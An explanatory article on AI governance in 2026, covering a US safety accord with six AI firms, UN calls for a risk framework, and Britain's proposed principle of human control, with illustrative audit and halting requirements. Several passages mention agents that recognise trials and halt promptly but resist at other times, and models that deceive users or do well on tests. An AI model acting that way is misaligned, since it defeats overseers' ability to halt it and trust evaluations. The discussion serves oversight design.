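President Trump signed the American accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 29 September. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

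In December, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, also reported a January date for board reviews. The auditors may therefore start work before they have a common standard to audit against. In those first weeks, they could do little more than check whether a company follows its own rules.

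What an audit can establish depends on how specific the January standards are. Suppose they required a company to monitor every session in which an AI agent can change the company's own software. To use invented numbers, an auditor could pick 300 of 60,000 sessions at random and check them for monitoring records. If all 300 had records, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that the company had monitored at least 99% of the sessions, which still allows for up to 600 unmonitored ones. The audit would not show whether the monitoring software detects an agent doing something wrong. If the standards only called for "appropriate" monitoring, different auditors could approve quite different practices.

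On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on states to develop within a year a "principles-based" framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

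Common methods would be an advance, even without common limits. The panel reports that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. Two laboratories might therefore test the same model and correctly report different results, with one finding unsafe answers in 2% of its English tests and the other in 11% of its Amharic tests (invented figures). An agreed method would specify which languages to test, so that a government in East Africa would not have to rely on an English result.

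Guterres cannot require states to do any of this, and his term ends on 31 December 2026. A report by the news agency AFP, carried in The Express Tribune, said international regulation appears "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead.

### Britain's principle of human control

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations should agree on the core principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to reach a Manchester Compact. The proposal would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

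The word "always" makes the principle demanding. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Britain's own AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. A government that took the principle literally might have to stop companies from releasing such systems until there was proof that the safety methods work on them.

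A less absolute version could use the three expectations that the scientific panel found lacking. All the figures below are illustrative.

| Expectation | Possible requirement | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | An authorised person can halt an agent, and every other agent it has started, within 30 seconds in at least 99% of trials | Whether anyone notices in time that the agent needs halting |
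| Reversibility | The company can undo every change an agent made to its files in the past 24 hours | Emails already sent, payments already made and secrets already disclosed |
| Accountability | A register names the person responsible for each agent at work | Whether one person can keep track of 500 agents |

The requirement on intervention also has the weakness the panel identified, because an agent that recognises a trial might halt promptly but resist on another occasion. Unannounced trials during ordinary work would provide better evidence, though a hospital would not want its scheduling agent halted on a busy morning.

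Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Both accepted the G20's AI principles in 2019, but those were non-binding and set no thresholds. It should be easy to get agreement on the word "control" again, but much harder to get it on the 30-second threshold.

### Preparation or postponement?

Supporters of the new UN bodies argue that governments need shared evidence before they can agree on requirements. According to Mila, a Canadian AI institute, the panel's co-chairs described their report as a common baseline for all governments, including those of countries that do not develop AI. The panel cites an estimate that 118 countries take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. Rules that a few rich states wrote without them might not suit other countries and might win little support. Aneja and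 Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, see the Dialogue as a rare opportunity at a time when other forums for cooperation are shrinking.

The technical argument for waiting is stronger. The vehicle forum could write a braking formula because engineers knew how quickly people react and how hard cars can brake. Nobody knows as much about when a language model will deceive its users. A limit based on today's tests might favour models that are good at recognising when they are being tested.

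Sceptics can argue that the process is slow and that a government opposed to any limits can attend every session without giving anything up. States decided to create the two bodies in September 2024 and will review the Compact in September 2027. In that time, the process is due to produce reports, meetings and a set of common understandings, which the resolution describes as an input to "further discussions". The weapons talks were also extended by two years in November 2026.

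New forums can also give governments a reason to delay their own laws. Britain intends to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, although members of parliament want stronger oversight at home (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). The UN resolution does not require governments to reach international agreement before they legislate. At the launch of the panel's report, Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The panel warns that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is complete.

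Earlier environmental agreements offer some support to each side. Governments set up a scientific panel on climate change in 1988 and signed a framework convention in 1992, but the first binding limits on emissions took effect only in 2005. They moved faster on the ozone layer. In 1987 they agreed to cut the production of harmful chemicals while scientists were still establishing the cause of the hole over Antarctica, and they tightened the limits as the evidence improved. That treaty worked partly because officials could measure how many tonnes of a chemical a factory produced.

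Waiting therefore makes sense for deception and hidden abilities, which nobody can yet measure reliably. But there is little reason to wait on things an inspector could already check, such as how quickly an agent halts, whether a company reports incidents on time, or whether a chatbot discloses that it is a machine. Governments could set provisional limits on these now and revise them later.

The scientific panel could help separate the two groups without exceeding its mandate. It plans a brief on governance instruments and how to evaluate their effectiveness. It can report how long current systems take to halt and how reliably laboratories can measure that time, but it cannot tell governments how many seconds to allow for halting an agent.
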